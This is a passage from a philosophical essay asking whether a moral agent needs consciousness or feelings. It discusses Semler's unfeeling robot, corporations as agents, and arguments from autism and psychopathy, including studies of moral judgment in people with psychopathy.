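Semler also suggests that an unfeeling being might have more desires for other people's good than for its own, since it would get no enjoyment from looking after itself. This is speculative, and such a being might equally have no interest in anyone's good. Véliz cites the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Semler's argument does not rule out an unfeeling being that is intelligent and indifferent. Such a being could still be a moral agent, since moral agents do not have to be good.

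### The zombie and the cyclist

Semler also imagines a philosophical zombie that has harmed someone and knows that it did wrong. Suppose the zombie reads a message while driving, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. It calls an ambulance. Later it tells her that reading at the wheel was wrong because it put her in serious danger for the sake of something that could have waited. It offers to pay for the bicycle and her lost wages.

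The zombie seems to understand why its act was wrong. To make the idea of understanding more precise, Semler uses a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why something is wrong can do the following, here applied to the accident:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why it was wrong. If the cyclist's brother explained it, the zombie could follow him.
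2. Explain it in her own words, as the zombie has done.
3. Draw the conclusion from the reasons. Told only that a driver endangered a stranger in order to read a message, the zombie could conclude that the driver acted wrongly.
4. Do the same in a similar case, such as that of a lifeguard who reads messages while children are swimming.
5. Give the right explanation when told only that the act was wrong. The zombie would mention the danger and leave out the colour of the car.
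6. Give the right explanation in the similar case.

None of these abilities is defined in terms of feeling, and the zombie has them all. Some philosophers think the list leaves too much out. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor say that moral agents must grasp "the fabric of moral life" in a rich and embodied way. Semler replies that most human beings would fail this test. Paulina Sliwa objects that people can know that something is wrong without being able to explain it, and that they often learn through their feelings what is wrong with it. But Sliwa allows that people reach moral understanding in several ways, and Semler argues that an unfeeling being could use one that doesn't require feelings. For example, it could use cognitive empathy to work out from what the cyclist says and does how frightened she is of going back on the road. Others argue from psychopathy and autism that cognitive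 empathy is not enough, but their argument depends on evidence about people.

The zombie lacks remorse, and it doesn't know what a broken leg or anything else feels like. Véliz and Himma would both point out that nobody could really punish it. Semler accepts that some kinds of praise, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, would be out of place with an unfeeling agent, but thinks it could still deserve credit for acting well. The zombie's lack of remorse also doesn't show that it failed to understand. A human driver might see perfectly well what he had done wrong and be too shocked to feel anything about it for a week.

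The zombie is an awkward example because it functions exactly as a human does, so it would falsely tell the cyclist that it felt terrible. She would have good reason to feel cheated if she found out. An honest robot could explain what it had done wrong, offer to pay, and add that it had no feelings about what happened. It would comfort her less than the zombie would, but it is a fairer test of whether understanding requires feeling, because nothing it said would depend on feelings it lacked.

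### Must a moral agent have felt something?

The remaining objection concerns what the zombie doesn't know. It can say that breaking the cyclist's leg was bad because it hurt her, but it has never felt pain. Véliz thinks people need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like in order to sympathize with others, though they need not have had every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour. Semler calls this the view that moral understanding needs a "kernel" of experience, and it is the hardest objection she faces.

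Semler replies that our own experience contributes less to moral understanding than we suppose. A person with depression could fairly object if someone claimed to understand it because she had been sad. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that someone is one. People don't know what it is like to be an octopus, yet they can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler also cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly how it felt.

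Semler admits that these people all have experiences of their own. Her examples show that a person can understand a kind of suffering she has not been through, but not that a being that had never felt anything could understand suffering. A reader can learn a new word from a dictionary because she already knows the words in the definition, but someone who knew no words could not. On the kernel view, a being similarly needs a few feelings of its own before it can understand feelings it has not had.

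Semler asks defenders of the kernel view to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough if one has never felt it, and why having felt pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

The first can be met, at least in part. Pain seems to be bad mainly because of how it feels. A being that has never felt anything can learn that people hate pain, that it keeps them awake and that they will pay to be rid of it. These are consequences or signs of pain. If asked why people hate pain so much, the being could only repeat what it had learned from others, that pain feels bad. So it is at least plausible that the zombie doesn't fully understand why it was wrong to break the cyclist's leg.

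The second is harder to meet. Suppose an official secretly throws away a man's ballot. The man never finds out, and his vote would not have changed the result. The official has wronged him, but the wrong causes him no pain, and it is hard to see how having once burned one's hand would help one understand it. The same is true of many broken promises and unfair decisions. A defender could say that we care about fairness only because people's lives can feel better or worse, but that is a controversial moral theory and needs its own argument.

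Véliz's remarks on psychopathy also weaken her position. She writes that a sense of pleasure and pain is enough for people to act as competent moral agents. People with psychopathy can feel pain but, in her view, lack moral emotions. Yet when she discusses them, she says that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and that moral emotions may also be needed. If so, the kernel does not explain moral understanding by itself.

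The kernel objection is therefore strong for cruelty but much weaker for unfairness or dishonesty. An unfeeling being might understand some wrongs fully and others only from the outside. Whether that would be enough depends on how much understanding moral agency requires. Semler says a lack of "richness" need not matter, but she doesn't say how much an agent could lack before it mattered.

### Corporations

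Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim that one could exist is somewhat speculative. Corporations might be an exception. Suppose a company learns that its heaters leak carbon monoxide and keeps selling them. People blame the company as well as its directors. It can investigate what went wrong, recall the heaters, compensate the families and change its rules. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a company has experiences. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such groups can be moral agents. If they are right, there are already moral agents that have no experiences.

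The obvious reply is that a company's members do have experiences. Somebody had to realize that carbon monoxide kills people and that this matters. One answer is that a group's judgment can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose that a parole board must release a prisoner if he is remorseful and poses little danger, and that its three members see the case like this:

| | Is he remorseful? | Does he pose little danger? | Should the board release him? |
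|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on each condition and let the decision follow from the results, the board will release him, although two of the three think it should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It suggests that the board's reasoning comes partly from its procedures and is not just the sum of its members' views. But every judgment in the table still came from a person who could feel.

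Corporations therefore don't show that a moral agent could exist with no consciousness anywhere in it. Semler recognizes this and doesn't rest her argument on them. But if groups are moral agents, the consciousness requirement is false as it stands, because the group itself feels nothing. Its defenders would have to say that a moral agent must either be conscious or depend on others who are. That change would make machines harder to exclude, because a program that had learned to make moral judgments from millions of examples written by people would also depend on conscious beings. Defenders would need to explain why depending on the members of a board counts but depending on the people who wrote the examples does not.

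### Who has to prove what?

Semler offers a weaker conclusion for readers who are not convinced that her robot would be a moral agent. She says that even if she has not shown that consciousness is unnecessary, she has shifted the burden of proof to those who think it is necessary. They must now explain why an unfeeling being would not properly meet the conditions she has discussed, or name a further condition that only a conscious being could meet.

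Every moral agent we know of, leaving groups aside, is conscious, but that doesn't seem enough to put the burden of proof on those who doubt that consciousness is necessary. Every one of them is also a primate that was once a child, and few people would conclude that a moral agent has to be either. The kernel view deserves an answer because it offers a reason why feeling should matter to understanding, at least where suffering is concerned. Nobody has given an equally good reason why feeling should matter to action or to moral concepts, and Semler's weaker conclusion seems right for those two requirements.

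Véliz also worries, like Johnson, that designers and owners will escape blame if people treat algorithms as moral agents. But as Semler observes, the consequences of something being a moral agent have no bearing on whether it is one.

Not everyone will accept Semler's conditions. She acknowledges that her argument won't persuade those who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker do. Neil Levy had defended the idea that access consciousness is all that responsibility needs, but Madva (2019) rejected it in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds.

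Some recent work avoids the disagreement. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys views on which an AI system might have moral standing, moral agency or personhood without consciousness, citing Semler's claim among them, and then considers only systems that it assumes have no experiences. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes a functional sense in which an AI system could have a morality of its own, and leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness. Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) is about moral standing, but it comes closer to answering Semler. It points out that on some plausible views only a phenomenally conscious being can be autonomous. If one of those views is correct, and moral agents must be autonomous, then autonomy is the further condition that Semler challenged her opponents to name.

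## How is the argument from psychopathy and autism supposed to work?

Defenders of the argument from psychology start with real people, whereas Himma and Semler argue about hypothetical beings. The defenders pick out groups whose members seem to lack some emotion, and ask whether those people are moral agents.

In 2010 the philosopher Lisa Damm gave a direct version of this argument. She proposed that a moral agent needs the capacities for moral judgment and moral motivation. She concluded that people with psychopathy, autistic people, and people with acquired sociopathy (callous or irresponsible conduct that develops after damage to the frontal lobes) should not count as full moral agents. She argued that each group falls short in a different way, and that the differences reveal three ways in which emotion contributes to moral motivation.

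Her two conditions seem separable. A woman who passes a dog locked in a hot car may see nothing wrong with leaving it there, which is a failure of judgment. Or she may judge that leaving it is wrong but feel no inclination to help, and walk on, which is a failure of motivation. Strong motivational internalists deny that the second case is possible. They think anyone who makes a moral judgment must be moved by it to some degree, even if self-interest moves them more. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* presents acquired sociopathy, a result of brain damage, as a challenge to this view. The philosopher Adina Roskies raised the challenge in 2003. Patients with the condition may still make moral judgments but no longer be moved by them.

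Damm says that people in these groups are not *full* moral agents, but they could still be moral agents, just as a person blind in one eye can still see. If emotion only makes someone a better moral agent, then people who lack some emotion are moral agents who find parts of morality harder, and an unfeeling being might be a moral agent too. To support the consciousness requirement, the cases would have to include people who are not moral agents at all because of something they don't feel.

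### Arguing to empathy and arguing from it

A related argument about autism takes the importance of empathy for granted. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), a blog post by an autistic author, attributes the argument to Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism* and sets it out in three steps: autistic people have an empathy deficit; empathy is a necessary component of moral agency; therefore autistic people have deficient moral agency. The author asks whether neurotypical people, whose minds work in the ways society treats as normal, have intact moral agency themselves.

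Barnbaum's argument can't be combined with Damm's kind of argument. Barnbaum assumes that moral agency requires empathy and draws a conclusion about autistic people. To show that moral agency requires feeling, one has to reason the other way, from defects in a group's moral agency to what moral agency requires. If the only reason to doubt autistic people's moral agency is that they supposedly lack empathy, those doubts can't be used as evidence that empathy is necessary.

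Reasoning about psychopathy can easily become circular too, because raters count callousness and lack of remorse towards the diagnosis. If researchers select people partly for being callous and then find that those people treat others callously, the researchers have learned little about why.

### What the inference needs

To show from a group of people that some capacity is necessary for moral agency, one has to establish that the group lacks the capacity, that it lacks moral agency, and that the missing capacity explains the missing agency. The possible findings are not equally informative:

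| | The group has moral agency | The group lacks moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| **The group has the capacity** | The capacity may or may not be necessary | The capacity is not enough by itself |
| **The group lacks the capacity** | The capacity is not necessary | The capacity may be necessary, or something else may be missing |

If even one group lacks the capacity but has moral agency, then the capacity isn't necessary for moral agency. A group that lacks both is much weaker evidence that the capacity is necessary, because both may be missing for the same reason, as when a storm cuts off a house's lights and its telephone.

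Psychopathy illustrates the difficulty. In *Autism and Sociopathy*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Holton (2009) points out that sociopaths (his term) seem to lack self-control in general, so their moral failings might be one more result of that. Self-control seems to be the ability to restrain one's emotions in light of what one judges best, so a lack of it would seem to be a fault in reasoning rather than feeling. But Holton also considers that self-control may itself depend on emotional signals, in which case the fault might be emotional. He tentatively concludes that morality and self-control both require some emotional input and some rational processing. That may well be right about human beings, but it makes it hard to use psychopathy to show that one particular missing feeling causes the moral failings.

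Damm counts people with acquired sociopathy, which results from damage to the frontal lobes, among those who are not full moral agents. In *Feeling for others*, the philosopher Heidi Maibom also uses evidence from people with frontal damage, but to argue that someone can be motivated not to harm others without being able to feel empathy or sympathy. The two claims are compatible, because a person might avoid harming others and still lack much of the moral motivation that Damm has in mind. But if Maibom is right, neither empathy nor sympathy is necessary for one of the most basic kinds of moral conduct.

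A capacity can also depend on something without consisting of it. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgment. Eggers adds that even if they were both, this would not be good grounds for concluding that moral judgments are made of emotions. Chess players need oxygen, for example, but oxygen is not part of a chess move. If emotion supports moral judgment in human brains in a similar way, a different kind of being might make moral judgments without emotion.

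### A paradox about autism

Autism matters so much to this dispute because it might supply the refuting case. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith presented the problem in *Autism, Morality and Empathy* as a paradox. As Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, reports it, the paradox has four parts:

1. Empathy is the only source of morality. De Vignemont and Frith call this the Humean view, after David Hume, who traced morality to our capacity to share other people's feelings.
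2. People who have no empathy should have no morality.
3. Autistic people show a lack of empathy.
4. Autistic people show a sense of morality.

If people without empathy have no morality, and autistic people have no empathy, then autistic people have no morality, whatever the source of morality is. Giving up the Humean view is therefore not enough to avoid this conclusion. A philosopher who thinks that reason is a second source of morality must also deny that people without empathy have no morality.

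The paradox is weaker than it looks, though, because "a lack of empathy" can mean less empathy than usual, whereas the second statement is about people who have none. Even on the Humean view, a person with some empathy could have some morality.

Damm gives up the last statement, at least in part, since she denies that autistic people are full moral agents. The philosopher Michael Slote, who bases morality on empathic caring, also keeps the Humean view. Driver quotes his reply to those who cite autism against it. He says that some autistic people may be capable of empathy but miss social cues, and that many have a strong emotional connection with animals. Where they do seem to lack empathy, he suspects that their motive is to fit in or please others, which isn't a genuinely moral motive.

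Each of Slote's suggestions could be true of some people, but together they mean that no evidence could count against his theory. If an autistic person is plainly concerned for others, Slote can say that they have empathy after all, and if they plainly have no empathy, he can say that they weren't acting morally. To test the theory, he would need a way to recognize a moral motive without looking for empathy behind it.

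De Vignemont and Frith's own answer uses a distinction from *Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome* (Frith and de Vignemont, 2005). (Asperger syndrome is a former diagnosis that psychiatrists now include in autism.) In an egocentric stance, a person represents somebody else in relation to herself, as "you". In an allocentric stance, she represents the other person's existence or state of mind as independent of her, as "he" or "she". If a woman's brother has stopped answering her messages, she might take an egocentric stance and wonder what she did to upset him, or take an allocentric stance and remember that he works nights in December. De Vignemont and Frith hope this distinction will help predict what an autistic sense of morality is like. According to *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (Aaltola, 2014), they think autistic people can detect emotions but concentrate on rules,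 and may have difficulty connecting the two.

### Kennett's case for duty without empathy

Kennett's *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) gave the paradox much of its force. She accepts that autistic people lack empathy but thinks that some of them become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010), while people with psychopathy do not. Since both groups lack empathy but only one is amoral, she concludes that lack of empathy can't be what makes people with psychopathy amoral.

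If Kennett is right about autistic people, empathy is not necessary for moral agency. But a lack of empathy could still play a part in psychopathy, because autistic people might have something that makes up for a lack of empathy and that people with psychopathy are also missing.

Kennett thinks autistic people do have something of this kind, which she calls "reverence for reason". She takes the idea from Immanuel Kant, who held that an act has moral worth only if the person does it out of duty. On Kennett's view, autistic people can see that other people's interests are reasons in the same way as their own, even when they have great difficulty working out what those interests are.

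One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, who described an encounter with someone sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what. Touch turned out to help. Kennett interprets this as a concern to do the right thing, whatever that might be.

Bollard (2013) replies in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* that Sinclair could have had any of three motives. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, as Kennett believes, or to fit in by doing whatever people normally do when somebody cries. Or the tears may have moved Sinclair to want to comfort the person, which would be affective empathy. Only the first of these motives would be reverence for reason.

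Bollard is also unconvinced by Kennett's example of Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist. Grandin told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she had built a mental library of "videos" of how people behave, which she replayed until she could predict what they would do. Kennett calls this a "cold" method because it engages the intellect and makes no essential use of emotion. Bollard replies that Grandin may simply have been trying to make the world more intelligible. This reply seems right, since a confidence trickster could study people in the same way.

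So neither example establishes that the person acted from duty. But nobody can prove that a neurotypical person who comforts a stranger is acting from duty either, and we don't usually doubt her moral agency for that reason. The question is whether autistic people can act for moral reasons, not whether Sinclair did so on one occasion. Someone who comforts a stranger to fit in may still return a lost wallet the next day because it is the right thing to do.

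### Which kind of empathy?

Bollard's main objection is that autism and psychopathy impair different kinds of empathy. Kennett defines empathy as imagining oneself in another person's position and coming to feel that person's emotion as a result. This implies that anyone who can't imagine the other person's position won't feel the emotion. Bollard denies this, because she reads the evidence as showing that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy but largely keep their affective empathy, while people with psychopathy have difficulty with affective empathy but largely keep their cognitive empathy.

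She illustrates the autistic pattern with Jerry, a fourteen-year-old autistic boy who disappeared during a family trip to a Mexican border town. His family searched for him all day. He had walked ten miles back to their hotel and had not told anyone, because it had not occurred to him that they would worry. Sinclair described this kind of difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring". In support, Bollard cites experiments in which autistic people responded emotionally to others' distress once it was obvious enough for them to notice.

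If Bollard is right, the third part of the paradox is true of cognitive empathy and mostly false of affective empathy. Autistic people would then show that someone can be a moral agent with impaired cognitive empathy, but not that someone can be one without affective empathy.

Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality*, analysed ten autobiographies by autistic people and concluded that the writers do empathize, though in different ways from neurotypical people. They take this to support sentimentalism, the view that morality has its source in feeling. If autistic people have both empathy and moral agency, they are not a counterexample to the claim that moral agency requires empathy. But this doesn't show that the claim is true, because they would also fit a theory on which empathy is merely common among moral agents.

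Writers have attributed a lack of empathy to both autistic people and people with psychopathy. In *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, the philosopher Dana Nelkin likewise appeals to different kinds of empathy to explain how the first group could be morally accountable if the second is not. She looks for what she calls dissociable deficits, meaning that a person can have one without the other, and distinguishes them at both the neural and the psychological level. This is better than comparing two whole diagnoses. It also raises the standard of evidence, because we can no longer draw conclusions about one kind of empathy from a finding about another.

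Aaltola makes the most ambitious claim for affective empathy, treating it as the baseline of moral agency, with further tiers above it. In her view, people with psychopathy can reason but lack both affective empathy and moral agency. She defends this view against four criticisms: that autism refutes it, that psychopathy is mainly a failure of reason, that much moral behaviour has nothing to do with empathy, and that we need reason when empathy fails.

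Aaltola responds to the claim that psychopathy is a failure of reason partly by arguing that the failures of reason may come from emotional ones. She also describes a "re-iterated" form of empathy, in which we imagine how others would see us. A man tempted to cheat on his taxes can't easily feel for a victim, but he can imagine an honest neighbour's contempt. This makes empathy relevant to more of morality but also less basic, since Aaltola accepts that the man would usually need to share some norms with his neighbour to guess what the neighbour would condemn.

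Bollard gives affective empathy a more modest role. She says her argument doesn't require anyone to give up Kant, although Coelho and colleagues describe her as a sentimentalist. She points out that Kant thought we should seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because our natural compassion can prompt us to do what the thought of duty alone might not. Before a person can ask whether she has a duty to help, she has to notice that someone needs help, and affective empathy is one way of noticing. According to Bollard, people with psychopathy fail at this earlier stage.

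This is plausible, but if Grandin's mental videos help her to recognize other people's needs, as in Bollard's own example, then affective empathy is not the only way to recognize them. Bollard claims only that affective empathy is "at least sometimes" necessary for morally worthy action. That could be true of human beings without being true of Semler's imaginary robot, which would learn of people's pain by listening to them or looking at their brains.

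Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, autism, and basic moral emotions*, suggests that the only kind of empathy people need to acquire moral concepts is emotional contagion, the involuntary catching of another person's feelings. He thinks this explains why autistic people can understand and use emotions such as guilt and shame, while people with psychopathy struggle to tell moral norms from other norms. Driver, however, writes that autistic people don't seem to catch other people's emotions, and that they are moral agents because they care about others anyway. Both consider autistic people moral agents, but they disagree about whether autistic people have the capacity that Ramirez considers essential. Philosophical argument can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what autistic people feel.

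### Caring instead of empathy

Driver thinks philosophers who base morality on feeling have tied it too closely to empathy. She distinguishes four meanings of the word: putting oneself in someone's position, which a swindler can do; catching someone's emotion; feeling the emotion that suits the person's situation, as when we feel sad for a man who doesn't know he is dying; and sympathy, which is feeling *for* someone. Catching emotions can even get in the way of helping. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to suppress what she feels, or she will be too overwhelmed to help anyone.

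Driver thinks a moral agent must care about doing the right thing and be able to reflect on her own feelings. For example, a father who notices that he always takes his elder daughter's side can decide not to trust that feeling. Driver thinks autistic people meet both conditions. Their difficulty is in finding out what other people want, which may be why some feel so anxious when they have to act in an unfamiliar situation.

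In 2008, Victoria McGeer agreed with Kennett that autistic people can be moral agents without the usual sort of empathy, but she denied that reason alone moves them. She argues that many autistic people have a strong desire for order, which makes rules important to them. According to Driver, McGeer distinguishes three concerns that can support moral agency. A person may feel compassion for other people, care about her place in society, or care about how she fits into some larger, cosmic order. An autistic woman who refuses to let a colleague jump the queue might be upset that something is out of order rather than sorry for the people behind him.

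McGeer therefore gives up the claims that empathy is the only source of morality and that people without it can have none, but she still holds that moral agency depends on feeling. This makes her view much harder to test, because a person without compassion would not refute it, nor would a person with no interest in rules. Refuting it would require a moral agent who had no concerns of any of the relevant kinds.

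Driver's view makes it harder to show that moral agency requires experience. She says that for a sentimentalist, the basis of moral commitment is desire. Catching someone's grief involves feeling something by definition, but having a desire may not, if a desire is a state that guides what a being does, as Semler argues. A weaker emotional requirement accommodates autistic people more easily, but it also gives less reason to exclude a being that feels nothing.

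### Not sharing a feeling and not understanding it

The argument about psychopathy needs a further step, from a lack of feeling to a lack of responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker tried to supply it in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011). He argues that the emotional deficiency of people with psychopathy makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and therefore not morally responsible. He denies that we can settle whether they are responsible by testing whether they can tell moral rules from mere conventions. Elsewhere he describes the psychopath as someone for whom "the plight of others makes no emotional dent".

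Finlay (2011) objects in *The Selves and the Shoemaker* that "emotional deficiency" and "insensitive" each have two meanings. An emotionally deficient person may fail only to share other people's emotions, or may also fail to understand them. A person who is insensitive to a reason may be unaware of it, or may be aware of it and not care.

Suppose a man sells his mother's wedding ring to pay for a holiday. He might not realize that she will be upset. He might realize this but not see that it is a reason to keep the ring. Or he might see that it is a reason and be unmoved. He is unaware of something in the first two cases, but in the third he is indifferent.

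Shoemaker says people with psychopathy fail only to share emotions. If so, the man should know that his mother will be upset and why other people think this matters. His coldness would explain his indifference, but indifference is a poor excuse. As Finlay says, it would be too easy to escape blame if people only had to be unmoved by reasons they knew about. If the man can't recognize the reason, he has a better excuse, but then his failure isn't explained by his not sharing his mother's feelings. Shoemaker's argument seems to work only if "insensitive" changes its meaning partway through.

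Shoemaker could reply that recognizing a reason partly consists in being moved by it. On that view, the man who is not moved has not really recognized the reason. Finlay answers that people with psychopathy seem to be reporting what others consider wrong, since they take so little notice of it in their own conduct. Someone with a normal understanding of other people's emotions should be good at such reports. Yet in the studies that Shoemaker relies on, people with psychopathy often gave unusual reasons for their verdicts. Finlay concludes that they probably have some difficulty understanding emotions, not just sharing them.

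Finlay's objection to Shoemaker is stronger than his own diagnosis. Many people sincerely believe that lying is wrong and lie anyway, so a gap between verdicts and conduct doesn't show that someone is only repeating other people's opinions. Finlay also acknowledges a survey of the research in which Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found no conclusive evidence that people with psychopathy judge moral questions less competently than other people. If they judge them just as competently, there may be no failure of understanding to explain.

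Finlay adds in a footnote that people with psychopathy might identify emotions only as someone born blind identifies colours. Shoemaker told Finlay that he had meant this. But Finlay insists that this would still be a failure to understand, because a person can know what an emotion is like without sharing it. A retired soldier who has had panic attacks knows what a panicking recruit is going through, and may feel calm beside him. If the comparison with blindness is right, what matters is whether a person has ever had the feeling, rather than whether he shares it with others. The case would then support Véliz's view that moral understanding needs some experience of one's own more than it would support any theory of empathy.

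Agreeing on a diagnosis would not settle whether people with psychopathy are responsible for what they do. Shoemaker suggests that they may be criminally but not morally responsible, since they can at least see that prison is worth avoiding. Finlay sketches the opposite view, partly to be contrary. If they can't vividly imagine how others will feel, perhaps they can't vividly imagine their own future feelings either, so the threat of prison may not restrain them. It could then be unjust to punish them for crimes they had no power to avoid, but still fair to judge them morally for their indifference.

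The weakest assumption in this sketch is that people with psychopathy inevitably commit crimes. Finlay takes it from a psychologist who suggests that those who have never been in prison have just never been caught, a claim that would be very hard to disprove.

### Everyone in these groups has experiences

Comparing people who have autism, psychopathy or frontal lobe damage with other people can test whether moral agency requires particular emotions, but not whether it requires subjective experience. Testing that would take a subject with no experience at all, and people in all three groups see colours, taste food and feel pain. At most, some of them lack particular emotions.

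Kennett's argument therefore gives less support than it might appear to for the idea that an unfeeling being could be a moral agent. "Cold" describes how Grandin works out what other people feel, not her inner life. Bollard recounts that when Sacks told Grandin about a young man whose violent tics had led him to blind himself, the story affected her deeply. If Grandin is a moral agent without the usual kind of empathy, her other feelings may be what make her one, as McGeer thinks, and Semler's robot would lack those feelings too.

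Aaltola's view that affective empathy is necessary for moral agency implies that an unfeeling being can't be a moral agent, because affective empathy is by definition something one feels. But the clinical cases can't show that the *feeling* is the necessary part. When a woman winces at a stranger's injury, she feels something, but she also attends to the stranger and takes his injury into account in what she does next. A person who doesn't react to others' distress may be missing all of this, so we can't tell from these cases whether he would have been a moral agent if his attention and priorities had shifted in the same way without any feeling.

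No other group of patients could provide the missing evidence either. People under a deep general anaesthetic may have no experiences, but they also can't notice, deliberate or act, so nobody could tell which of these losses had stopped them from acting morally. Himma could accept either Damm's verdict on autistic people or Kennett's without changing his conclusion. If Damm is right, some conscious people are not full moral agents, but Himma never said that consciousness was enough for moral agency. The moral agents who lack empathy, if Kennett is right that there are some, are still conscious.

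## Do people with psychopathy lack empathy or moral judgment?

Damm, Shoemaker and Aaltola all rely on the claim that people with psychopathy lack either moral judgment or feeling for others. The claim owes much to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man. The patient could talk about love and evil as other people do, but didn't realize that he didn't understand them. Robert Hare later drew on Cleckley's description when he built the PCL-R. If the comparison is right, psychologists should be able to detect these deficits about as easily as colour blindness.

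### Telling moral rules from conventions

If a teacher announces that pupils may talk without raising their hands, most people say that doing so is acceptable, but if the teacher announces that pupils may hit each other, most people say that hitting is still wrong. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three reliably draw this kind of distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces philosophers' interest in it to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators.

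In the moral/conventional task, an experimenter describes moral and conventional misdeeds and asks how serious each one is, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and why. The task attracted psychopathy researchers because it seems to distinguish people who understand moral rules from people who only repeat them. Someone who had only memorized a list of forbidden acts could say that hitting is wrong, but might not see that it would still be wrong if nobody forbade it.

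In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten men with psychopathy, all held in a treatment facility, and to ten people without it. He expected the men with psychopathy to treat moral rules as conventions and say that hitting was fine if the teacher allowed it. Instead, they tended to treat conventions as moral rules and say that even talking in class was wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair still counted this as a failure to distinguish the two kinds of rule, and he attributed it to a lack of empathy. He reasoned that a man who doesn't respond to a victim's distress has no special reason to see hurting someone as different from breaking a rule.

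Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out that only six of the ten men failed to draw the distinction that the comparison group drew. Blair had scored the men from their files, leaving out four of the checklist's items, and did not report how many fell below the usual threshold for psychopathy. The men also had a motive for seeming strict, since they may have thought that condemning everything would help them leave the secure hospital.

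Participants with that motive can make a good impression by calling every act wrong, which is a flaw in the task. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, made this harder with a forced-choice version that required participants to sort the acts into the two kinds. Among 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Some narrower groups of psychopathic traits helped explain performance, as did variables unrelated to psychopathy.

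Larsen (2022), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired*, adds that Blair could not fully repeat his own result in later studies of adults and children, and that no study since has found people with psychopathy unable to draw the distinction. By May 2019, Larsen reports, other publications had cited Blair's 1995 paper 1,723 times but the two follow-ups only 346 and 163 times. Philosophers such as Jesse Prinz and Victor Kumar relied on the 1995 result.

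### How strong is the link with moral judgment?

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. None of the studies used the moral/conventional task. Most used sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several. The rest used tests of moral reasoning derived from the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In the best-known item, a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Participants rank the considerations that bear on his choice, and they score higher for ranking the value of a human life first than for the risk that he might go to prison.

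The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was .14 (95% confidence interval .06 to .22), where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Psychopathy scores therefore account for about 2% of the variation in moral judgment scores. If scores follow a bell curve and researchers split a large group in half by psychopathy score, about 54 in 100 people in the more psychopathic half would show more unusual moral judgment than the typical participant, compared with about 46 in 100 in the other half. The relation is statistically significant, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is too weak to identify who has psychopathy.

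Even the average correlation of .14 may be too high. The average was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance and other checks found no clear sign of publication bias. Correlations also varied widely between studies, from −.41 among 90 offenders to .67 among 24 men from the community.

The average is also hard to interpret because Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the "psychopathic" answer, which many moral philosophers would also give. Psychopathy's correlation with answers to the dilemmas was .16. Its correlation with moral reasoning, which comes closer to testing whether someone understands morality, was .10 and not significant. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall,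 Watts and colleagues, 2017) reported similarly mixed results from 191 students. Those with more selfish and manipulative traits gave less weight to principled reasons, but they did not consistently choose differently in the dilemmas.

The 2016 team found a clearer difference when it pooled six studies of what people consider relevant to right and wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether an act harms someone (a correlation of −.26) and to whether it is fair (−.17). The team treats these as differences in taste, like preferring sweet food to salty. That seems too generous about harm, since a person who thinks suffering has little bearing on right and wrong has arguably missed something. But a correlation of −.26 is much too weak to show that people with psychopathic traits can't tell right from wrong.

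### Caring less about the rule

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. If a participant agrees to push him, we can't tell why from her answer alone. She may want to save as many people as she can, the rule against killing may not trouble her much, or she may generally prefer doing something to doing nothing.

Luke, Neumann and Gawronski, in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, separated them using the CNI model, which takes its name from consequences, norms and inaction. Researchers who use the model write each dilemma in four versions, varying whether a moral norm forbids the action or calls for it, and whether the action does more good than harm. A dilemma about an untested vaccine might look like this:

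| Version | Someone guided by consequences | Someone guided by norms | Someone who prefers inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
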